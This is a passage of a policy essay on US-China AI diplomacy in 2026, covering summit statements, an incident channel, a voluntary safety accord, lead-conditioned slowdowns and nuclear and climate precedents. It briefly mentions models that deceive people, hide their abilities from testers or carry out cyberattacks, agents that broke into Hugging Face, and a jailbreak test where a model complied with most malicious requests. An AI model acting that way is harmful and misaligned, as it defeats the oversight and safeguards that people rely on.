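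The public learned of the agreement from officials answering questions. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, particularly to keep non-state actors from getting hold of powerful models, Malay Mail (2026) reported. Five days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, and didn't mention non-state actors.

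The American and Chinese governments had both promised to talk, but apparently about different things. A Tsinghua scholar quoted by Malay Mail thought the agenda might extend to youth unemployment. Apart from attending the talks, neither government had promised to do anything if the other did. Without a date, it would also have been hard to say when either had broken its promise to meet.

Over the following weeks, each government considered restricting the other's access to its AI or its market. On 12 June Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, though it later lifted the order for Fable, according to Brookings. Quartz (2026) reported in July that the US was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, while Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on foreign access to China's best models. Such curbs could keep some models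 away from criminals, which was Bessent's stated aim, but each government was acting alone and partly against the other. Officials held the promised talks after about four months, on the weekend before the next summit.

### The September texts

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and this time both governments mentioned AI in their written statements. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American passage, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents it alongside the Chinese one.

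| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" | "AI" |
| Purpose of the new dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | The same |

The American and Chinese promises are clearly the same, and the only notable difference is the name used for the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", which was the one part of the agreement that anyone could check immediately. The Chinese government's text kept using "AI", as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

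Officials then described the shared text differently. Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). That goes further than an exchange of views. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

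Neither government offered to limit its AI in return for a limit on the other's, though they did write reciprocal terms for trade. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reported a consensus on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, but its passage on AI contained no number or matching rule. By late November, the two governments still had not made the tariff cuts final.

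It also left the incident channel without a definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to disclose. Before the summit, the US had proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats. Suppose a Chinese company's model broke into an American bank and Beijing said nothing. Washington could call the silence a breach, and Beijing could reply that it had seen only an ordinary crime. The two governments would need to agree beforehand on what counts as a breach, but they hadn't even agreed on what the channel was for.

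The summit may have done more for military communications. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. The memorandum could matter for AI if, for example, an autonomous drone strayed across a border.

### A refusal and an accord in the same week

On 26 September, within hours of the two texts appearing, Trump told reporters that the US "is not going to be putting on brakes". Asked about working with China, he said "I would rather not integrate", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He didn't withdraw from the dialogue or the channel, and didn't need to, since neither required the US to slow down. Xi had sounded more open at the summit, where he spoke of ensuring that AI's development "is always under human control", but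 he didn't say what China would do to ensure it (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026).

Three days after rejecting joint work, Trump signed a two-page White House accord with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train or deploy frontier models:

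1. Staff monitor models for dangerous abilities and for unintended hacking.
2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

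China wasn't a party to the accord and made no matching statement, so this wasn't a mirrored declaration. It is better understood as an American floor, since the companies accepted the controls regardless of what China did or whether Congress made them law. The auditor and the board would see a breach, while a Chinese official would learn of it only if somebody published the findings. The accord might well make American models safer, but it contains no promise to slow down.

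### The unwritten promise of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes positions close to those they had taken at their September meeting. The next day, however, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, which seemed to be the broadest promise so far.

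No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing it in different ways. In one version, humans should be involved in "any military decisions". In another, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would break the first rule, but probably not the second. An AI system that chose targets for a soldier to approve a few seconds later might satisfy both.

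Without a Chinese text, outsiders cannot tell whether Xi made the same promise, or whether either leader saw his own promise as depending on the other's. If China fielded a swarm of fully autonomous drones next year, American diplomats would have no Chinese text of the promise to cite. The 2024 statement was narrow and hard to check, but both governments published it.

The meeting doesn't seem to have softened either side's competitive policies. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The US had never offered to delay new restrictions, so it broke no promise, but the move was nearly the opposite of Xiao's suggestion that both governments avoid new restrictions just before they talk.

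### The case for acting in parallel

MacCarthy and Schonander think future understandings should be unconditional, like the 2024 statement, with each government announcing restraint that it wants anyway and asking for none in return. Officials and technical experts would meet regularly to compare tests and safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander reject two more ambitious plans. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that constrain China's AI development somewhat and American AI modestly. The analyst Paul Triolo wants the governments to define red lines, for example on cyberattacks and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander would wait to define red lines until the two sides had built a minimum of trust.

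Sheehan calls this kind of parallel action "AI safety in parallel". He thinks the most important decisions will be made inside the two countries, by leaders following national and political self-interest. Because even leading scientists don't yet know how to keep more powerful AI safe, he cares more about both countries getting better at safety than about both following the same rules.

Sheehan argues that the two sides should talk because silence encourages the worst assumptions. If American officials know nothing about Chinese testing, they will suppose that China has abandoned safety to win the race, and Chinese officials will suppose the same about the US. Being told that the other side takes a risk "very seriously" wouldn't help much, but Sheehan thinks a long technical discussion often makes it obvious whether they have really worked on the problem. Officials who hadn't would struggle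 to explain, for example, how their testing programme handles a model that hides its abilities.

This could matter considerably in the stag hunt, where restraint is the better choice once a government is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will also hold back. If technical talks raised the American estimate of that likelihood from 60 to 70 per cent, the US would have reason to hold back without a deal. Sheehan cautions that talks can show that Chinese officials understand a danger, but can't guarantee that China will act on it.

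Parallel action also protects safety work from diplomatic quarrels. If the US tested its models only because China did, a dispute over Taiwan could end the testing in both countries. Acting in parallel avoids bargains such as trading chips for safety, which Sheehan and Brookings both oppose. The White House accord fits Sheehan's prediction, since American companies accepted new controls in the same week that Trump ruled out working with China.

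The weakness of parallel action is that it can produce only what each government already wants. Suppose a country loses 1 by running a safety test and gains 2 from avoiding accidents. It will run the test whatever its rival does. In the earlier example, a country that stops large training runs for a month loses 1, and its pause brings each country 0.6. Neither will stop alone, though both would gain if both stopped. With better information, a government might decide that a pause is worth more than it thought. Otherwise, nothing else in the approach would produce a slowdown. Sheehan accepts that his approach "might well prove insufficient" and that governments would then have to adapt quickly.

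### The case for stating a condition

Before the September summit, the Center for American Progress argued that the US should ask China directly whether it would discuss slowing frontier AI development. Its report proposed five outcomes for the talks, and these can be compared with the AI passages the two governments published.

| Proposal | September outcome |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | An incident channel, with no definition of an incident |
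| A definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require steps to slow development | None |
| A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A dialogue with a date, on risks and benefits in general |
| A declaration that research on controlling AI should be public | None |
| A joint statement by the two presidents about losing control of AI | Separate texts that don't mention it |

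Washington and Beijing adopted versions of the proposals that required them to talk, but not the proposal to define a genuine threat. Such a definition could eventually have served as a trigger for halting training. For instance, the two governments might agree that a model able to shut down a power grid without human help threatens both. They could then promise that if either found such a model, both would halt larger training runs until they had a safeguard.

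The idea of a definition came from the Chinese side. The China Central Television post published before the September talks set two conditions, the first of which was that the two countries separate any "genuine security threat" from ordinary competition over technology. The Center for American Progress also cites a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of abilities that could cause serious harm. This has the beginnings of a conditional offer, though it is still a long way from one.

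Beijing would like American chip controls to be treated as a matter of competition, while Washington defends them as a matter of security. Even a single model can involve both. When Anthropic found in April that Mythos could discover unknown flaws in software, it withheld the model from general release and gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems. By July the programme had 150 members in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, according to Brookings, and Anthropic had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. An American official could see this as a responsible release, while a Chinese official might see a foreign company that could find flaws in China's networks but was helping only organisations elsewhere to fix theirs.

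A shorter list would be easier to agree on. Both governments would presumably see a model that helps an amateur make a new pathogen as a threat, and a model that writes better advertisements as competition. They could start with the first kind and leave software flaws until later. Bessent made a similar distinction after Shenzhen, saying that keeping humans in charge of major military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

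The second condition was that the US prove its rules bind its own companies. The post asked Washington to investigate those companies, publish how their "identification mechanisms" work, and subject the mechanisms to third-party audits. The Center for American Progress argued that the US had largely met this demand. It noted that by September the US had restricted access to Fable and Mythos and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6, while the secret federal framework exempted Chinese open-weight models. American developers therefore faced more restrictions in the American market than Chinese developers.

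The accord of 29 September added a promise of outside audits a few weeks after the Chinese post asked for them. Nothing suggests that Trump was responding to the post, but American negotiators can now cite that promise as progress on the second condition. It would be much more persuasive if the government published its framework and the companies published summaries of their audits, since Chinese officials have little reason to accept rules they aren't allowed to read.

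Explicit reciprocity can also give China some influence over American AI development. The Center for American Progress thinks the Communist Party is probably less afraid of Chinese laboratories, which the party believes it can control, than of an American laboratory rushing out a dangerous model. If so, China can't remove the danger it fears most through parallel measures at home. It would have to persuade the US to change, and offering restraint in return is one of the few ways to do that.

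One good objection is that a government that offers safety work in exchange for concessions may do less of it until it gets them. Another is that the two sides could spend years arguing over the definition of a threat. But the two approaches suit different measures. Testing and research on control are worth doing alone, while a country that slows down alone gives up a lot. The two camps differ mostly on timing. MacCarthy and Schonander want to build trust first and discuss limits later, which is sensible if there are years to spare, but the Center for American Progress doubts that there are.

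### Bush and Gorbachev in 1991

Paired statements that contain specific steps can greatly change what states do. On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts in American nuclear forces without a treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev responded with Soviet cuts eight days later.

| | Bush, 27 September | Gorbachev, 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range weapons on land | Destroy all nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy the same types, and nuclear mines |
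| Short-range weapons at sea | Remove them from surface ships and attack submarines | The same |
| Long-range forces | Take bombers and hundreds of missiles off alert | The same |
| Further steps | Cancel several new missile programmes | Stop nuclear tests for a year and cut the army by 700,000 |

Bush invited the Soviet Union to respond but didn't delay his main cuts until it answered. The two sides' promises were similar but not identical, and no inspectors checked compliance. Both sides still acted quickly. By the middle of 1992 the US had brought the short-range weapons home from its ships, and Russia had collected those left in the other former Soviet republics. The US finished dismantling its nuclear artillery shells in 2003.

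The weak point was verification, because nobody outside Russia could count the warheads in its storage sites. In 2004 a senior State Department official expressed considerable concern that Russia had not fully kept its promises, and Russia still has many more short-range nuclear weapons than the US. The US didn't reverse its own cuts over these doubts, because it had never made them depend on a count.

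Bush also had his own reasons to want the cuts. Many of the American weapons had been meant to stop a Soviet army in Germany, which had just reunified, and the coup had made Washington fear that someone might steal or misuse Soviet warheads. Gorbachev had similar worries as his country fell apart. Parallel action worked well here because each leader's move made the other's easier to defend at home.

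Bush tried an explicit condition soon afterwards. In January 1992 he offered to scrap America's newest land-based missiles and cut its submarine warheads by about a third if the former Soviet states eliminated all their land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The offer led to the START II treaty of 1993, which never took effect. The US retired the missiles anyway, by 2005, but Russia still has land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The unconditional steps were faster and more durable. But with the condition, Bush was seeking a cut that Russia would not have made on its own, and the US didn't get it after the treaty failed.

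### The climate announcement of 2014

In November 2014, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their countries' climate targets together in Beijing. The US intended to cut its emissions by 26–28 per cent from 2005 levels by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 and aimed to get about 20 per cent of its energy from non-fossil sources by 2030.

Critics noticed at once that these promises differed. Senate Republican leader Mitch McConnell complained that China would have to do nothing for 16 years. But each target had a number and a date, so outsiders could eventually check it against energy statistics, and neither target depended on the other.

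The announcement helped the negotiations that produced the Paris Agreement a year later, because the two largest emitters had shown they would both take part. In September 2016 they formally joined the agreement together. Nine months later Trump said the US would leave. If China's target had been conditional on America's, Beijing could have dropped its own. Instead China stayed, and in 2020 Xi promised to reach carbon neutrality before 2060. By 2024, six years ahead of its target date, China got almost a fifth of its energy from non-fossil sources. American emissions were only about a fifth below their 2005 level, and the US was on course to miss its target.

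China's pledge did not depend on America's, so it was protected when the US left, but this also meant the US could leave without China reducing its own efforts. China had reason to continue because it wanted clean energy for its air quality and its manufacturers. A Chinese AI slowdown would be much less likely to survive an American withdrawal, because staying slow alone would leave China further behind.

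The AI statements resemble these two precedents in form, but contain almost no specific commitments. Bush named weapons to destroy, and Obama named a percentage and a year. A comparable first step on AI would be fairly easy to write. The US could announce that from 1 March every American model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations will have an outside audit for biological and cyber dangers before release, with a public summary within 60 days, and invite China to announce the same. Americans would benefit from the audits even if Beijing didn't respond, and anyone could check whether the summaries were published. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

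## Restraint that depends on staying ahead

Auditing AI systems before release sets a country back little, whatever its rival does, while a slowdown sets it back much more. Some Americans who want a slowdown would start one without waiting for China to respond, but would continue only while the US stays ahead. Under this *lead-conditioned restraint*, a country slows down while its lead exceeds a safety margin and speeds up when it doesn't. The lead is how long the rival would need to reach the leader's current position, and the margin is the shortest lead the leader will accept.

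### Six months to spend once

Suppose the US is nine months ahead of China and wants to stay at least three months ahead. It can give up six months of its lead. If it halts completely and China continues at its usual pace, the lead falls to three months after half a year. If the US instead works at half China's speed, it loses half a month every month, so the slowdown can last a year. After that, the US has to keep pace with China, and it can't slow down again until it has rebuilt its lead.

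The six months depend on the size of the lead and the rival's speed, and nobody knows either well. If Chinese developers start working 50 per cent faster, they can do in six months what would have taken them nine.

| Situation | Lead in months | Months to spend above the margin |
|---|---|---|
| The US is nine months ahead | 9 | 6 |
| The lead might be only six months, and the US plans for that | 6 | 3 |
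| China works 50 per cent faster | 6 | 3 |
| China works twice as fast | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| The lead might be only six months, and China works 50 per cent faster | 4 | 1 |

Finke's estimate of the real American lead, about seven months, would leave four months to spend.

The calculations above may be too pessimistic, because they assume that China's speed doesn't depend on America's. In Gan's model, the follower gets much of its knowledge by copying the leader, so a leader that slows down but doesn't stop can stay ahead indefinitely.

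### How a lead affects the care a leader takes

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formally models the idea that a lead gives a team room to take precautions. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

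A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' *enmity*. When *e* is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable one wins, and its lead, Δ, determines how careful it can be. Let its safety level be *s*. To overtake it, the second team would have to set its own safety level just below *s* − Δ, which would also be its chance of success. By staying behind, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore has no reason to challenge the leader as long as *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or

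*s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this condition. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, that level is only 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If the enmity is 0.5, the same lead allows a level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent.

All the teams in the model are equally hostile, but the derivation depends on the follower's enmity, because the follower decides whether to cut corners and challenge. A policy that lengthens a lead by holding the rival back can therefore reduce safety if it also makes the rival more hostile. For example, if chip controls raised the American lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and Chinese enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the safety level the US could maintain would fall from 0.6 to 0.5.

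The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, for teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% |

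A race with more teams is usually more dangerous. When every team's capability is known, this is because the top two are likely to be closer together. Knowing about capabilities also adds danger, because a team that learns it is weak, or nearly level with a rival, can see that cutting corners might decide the race.

Both patterns have exceptions. If enmity is low and skill matters little, teams can be safer when they know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, having more teams can be safer, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

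The finding that knowing a rival's progress can increase danger is a problem for any slowdown. A government can't apply a rule about its lead without measuring the lead, and inspections to verify a deal would show each country how close the other is. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can also get in the way of the trust an agreement needs. The teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't make binding deals, so the model doesn't show that inspections would make an enforceable agreement more dangerous.

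### Amodei's case for a limited slowdown

Dario Amodei is the best-known advocate of restraint that depends on staying ahead. In his September essay, he wrote that pausing made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have had little use for the time. Studying dangerous AI using that period's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so there is much more to learn from them. They are also speeding up the work of building their successors. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

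His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, to check their safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

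Anthropic committed itself to outside evaluators whether or not its competitors did the same, and had begun working with them by November.

Amodei argued that any slowdown by democracies before China slows down should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), a hostile commentary, quotes the passage. If American companies slowed by more than their lead, Amodei argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and run the risks that those companies were trying to avoid. Even if the Chinese projects escaped disaster, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones directed by AI.

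The year or two that Amodei wants is much longer than the four months that Finke's estimate would leave. This helps explain why he combines a slowdown with tighter export controls, since a longer lead would allow a longer slowdown. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, estimated that American models were at least several months ahead and proposed extending that lead to between 12 and 24 months. With a three-month margin, that would leave between 9 and 21 months for a slowdown.

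Anthropic wants Washington to stop chip smuggling and prevent Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centres. It also wants action against *distillation*, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model. Its argument that a longer lead is possible rests mainly on computing power. It cites an analysis which found that the Chinese company Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027.

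The paper also argues that a large lead is good for safety, because if Chinese developers are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic adds that the prospects for talks with China are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage".

Anthropic has some evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. In 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results from safety evaluations. In an American government test that used a common trick to get round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures cover published tests and safeguards against misuse, so they are weak evidence about which country is more likely to lose control of a model.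 Shultz disputes that American companies are carefully preventing such failures, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's.

Anthropic would also benefit commercially from restrictions on Chinese AI. According to Stan, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that the company competes with Chinese open models. This commercial interest is a reason to check Anthropic's claims about China, but not to reject them.

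In his November essay, Amodei still wanted to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also argued that the US had other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That is a good answer to Bessent's "We can't pause", because a country that is seven months ahead can delay somewhat without losing its lead, even if its rival never slows down. It can also begin without the rival's consent or inspections of the rival's data centres.

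Amodei would make a partial slowdown depend on the American lead, but he would attach a different condition to a complete stop. In December, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause only if it included a verifiable global freeze with China.

### How much time the measures buy

Anthropic's delays are a small test of this approach. The company postponed the start of its next model's main training from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that it also reassigned more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects. Anthropic introduced a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model to improve future ones, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

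A waiting period slows the loop in which each model helps to build the next. If a company finishes a much better model on 1 March and has to wait 90 days, its researchers must work with the older model until 30 May. Amodei wants a law that would set the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days at first and let an agency extend it.

The AI Futures Project estimated how much time such waiting periods would gain. The figures Lifland reports are medians with wide uncertainty ranges.

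| Waiting period | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Either wait would gain much more time than the six-week training delay, which would gain only two or three days. The difference is plausible because Anthropic's staff can use what they learn during the delay once training starts in January. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The 14-day figures assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

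A two-month delay would fit comfortably within the six months of the example, and within the four left by Finke's estimate. The US could therefore probably delay for the 60 to 90 days and stay ahead without any promise from China. The six-week delay barely reduced the US lead, so it is poor evidence that Anthropic would accept a slowdown that reduced it much more.

However, one company can't use a national lead to slow AI development by itself. If OpenAI is level with Anthropic, a long halt at Anthropic mostly makes OpenAI the American leader. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, warn that if one major developer refused to slow down, almost as much risk would remain as before. Companies would first have to agree on what a slower pace means, for example whether it limits computing power or models' abilities. The president might also be able to use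 antitrust law to stop them from coordinating.

If Lifland is right that making AI safe will take many years, even a 24-month lead would end long before the work was done. A lead at the upper end of Anthropic's target would be almost long enough if Amodei's year or two is sufficient.

### A rule that only one country can use

Suppose China adopted the American rule, also with a three-month margin. If the US were nine months ahead, the rule would let China develop AI as fast as it could. The US would slow down until its lead was three months, and then both would develop AI at full speed. If the two countries started less than three months apart, neither would slow down.

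Two countries that follow the rule therefore end up in a close race, which Anthropic's paper treats as the dangerous outcome. In the paper's bad scenario for 2028, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. A leader that gives up all but three months of its lead ends up in much the same position, although it may have used the time to make its models safer.

The US could reduce this danger by insisting on a larger margin. With a 24-month lead and a 12-month margin, it could give up a year of progress and still be a year ahead. China would then have to accept staying a year behind for as long as the contest lasted. In its paper, Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line and expects the contest to be ongoing.

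China has little reason to agree to that. Its commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei eventually wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. A slowdown within that lead would require nothing from China in the first months, but Amodei's plan eventually needs China's cooperation for global coordination, and by then the US would have spent those months tightening restrictions on Chinese developers.

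A longer American lead might also delay a change in China's position. Singer, in his answers with Leicht, suggests that this position may change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. If Chinese models reach a dangerous ability nine months after American ones, Chinese officials will see that evidence at home nine months later. Sharing American test results could shorten the delay, if Chinese officials believed them.

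In the worst case, the follower attacks. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that a commanding American lead could make China think its time to act is running out. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed US companies were close to a decisive breakthrough. A lead meant to provide more time for safety could then reduce the time available. The risk is hard to estimate but presumably grows with the lead, and a government choosing how large a lead to seek should weigh it against the benefits.

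Bauschard also asks what each country is leading in. The US might have the best model for mathematics while China has more AI in its factories and robots. Restraint that depends on a lead requires a single number for that lead, and officials could choose the measure that gives the answer they want. An American official who opposed a slowdown could always find some field in which China was less than three months behind.

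### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In June 1946, the US was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give up that lead. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with uranium mining. The authority would have inspectors, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations. The US would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only after the controls were working.

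Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect. He also refused to give up the veto.

| | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What comes first | International control and inspection | A ban, and destruction of all bombs |
| What comes later | The US gives up its bombs | Detailed arrangements for control |
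| Who loses if the process stops halfway | The Soviet Union, which has opened its territory and has no bomb | The US, which has given up its bombs and can't see what the Soviets are building |

Each government wanted the other to take the greater risk during the transition. In December 1946 the commission voted ten to none for a report based on the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. The US kept building bombs, and its stockpile grew from about nine in mid-1946 to well over a hundred by the end of 1949.

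The order of the steps may not have decided the outcome. Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and he might have rejected any plan that put inspectors on Soviet territory. But Baruch's terms made refusal easy to justify. They also offered the Soviets more than Amodei's rule offers China, since the US promised to give up its monopoly eventually. Because the Soviets refused to stay behind even temporarily, China is unlikely to welcome staying behind indefinitely.

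A leading state can badly misjudge its lead, as estimates from the same years show. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviets might need 20 years to catch up, while several leading scientists expected about four. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the US had used its own. A government that relied on Groves's estimate and wanted to keep a five-year lead would have believed it had 15 years before its lead shrank to that margin, when the lead was already smaller.

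### A pause for whichever country is ahead

*Before parity*, an essay from April 2026, tries to repair the rule so that both the US and China can sign it. The essay responds to the discovery that Anthropic's Mythos model could find unknown flaws in software. Anthropic expects talks with China to go best when the US has a large lead. The essay draws on the history of nuclear weapons to predict nearly the opposite, that a credible conversation about controlling AI won't be possible until China has comparable abilities.

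That claim is probably too strong. The US and the Soviet Union signed their first nuclear test ban in 1963, when the US had several times as many warheads but the Soviets could already do it enormous harm. This suggests that a follower needs enough power to be worth bargaining with, though not parity, and that it may be less willing to talk if the leader waits for a 24-month advantage.

*Before parity* proposes that a country observe a "defensive catch-up period" when its new model crosses a defined threshold above the best existing models. Defenders could use the time to repair their systems. The US would go first, because it leads, and China would promise the same restraint if one of its models overtook America's. In return for Chinese restraint, the US could also let selected Chinese companies test their software with Mythos. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests and the companies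 would have limited use of the model.

This is less lopsided than Amodei's rule because the duty falls on whichever country is ahead. For example, the two governments could agree on a 90-day wait before general release for any model that finds twice as many serious flaws in a shared set of programs as the best public model. The US would wait until April if an American model passed that mark in January, and China would wait if a Chinese model passed a new mark the following year.

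The deal is hardest to sustain when the lead changes hands. China gives up nothing when it signs, because it is behind, and by the time it leads and has to pause, it has already benefited from the American pauses. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that a pause sets the leader back by 1 and benefits each country by 0.6. Each pause then leaves the leader with a net loss of 0.4 and the follower with a gain of 0.6, so the deal's value to each country depends on how often it expects to lead.

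| Share of thresholds that the US reaches first | Average value to the US | Average value to China |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.40 | +0.60 |
| 75% | −0.15 | +0.35 |
| 50% | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 25% | −0.15 + 0.50 = +0.35 | −0.15 |

Both countries gain from keeping their promises only if each expects to lead between 40 and 60 per cent of the time. If China overtook the US and expected to reach three-quarters of later thresholds before the US, it would do better to break its promise. The US faces the same temptation now, while it is ahead. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise of a unilateral pause, partly because competitors might carry on, shows how a leader can come to see such a duty as too burdensome.

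A leader that benefits enough from its own pause needs no promise from anyone. Had the pause been worth 1.2 to the leader, because its own banks and hospitals needed time to fix their software, it would have gained a net 0.2 by waiting. Anthropic held back Mythos from general release in April without any Chinese commitment. A reciprocal promise would therefore be most likely to survive a change in who leads if the pauses were short and protected the leader's own systems. A promise to halt training for a long time would be least likely to survive, because a long halt requires the leader to give up the most.

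The leader could also lose its position during a pause. With a nine-month lead, the US could wait 90 days and stay ahead, but if the lead were only two months, a Chinese developer working at full speed might overtake it before the 90 days were up. The duty to pause would then pass to China, and an American president would have to trust Beijing to begin its pause at once. A president who foresaw this might end the American pause early.

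Governments would also have to know which country was ahead. If China's best model were secret, only Beijing would know when China had taken the lead and had to hold back. When the two countries were nearly level, each could claim that the other was leading. Basing the trigger on a model's score in a shared test would avoid the need to compare countries, though a developer could still hide its model or submit a weaker one.

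China could make its promise more believable by acting on it before it takes the lead. Even if an American model were better, China could delay the release of its own strongest model for finding software flaws by 30 days and give Chinese and foreign defenders access in the meantime. Chinese companies often release open-weight models, which they can't recall, so even a short delay would give defenders time to prepare that they now lack.
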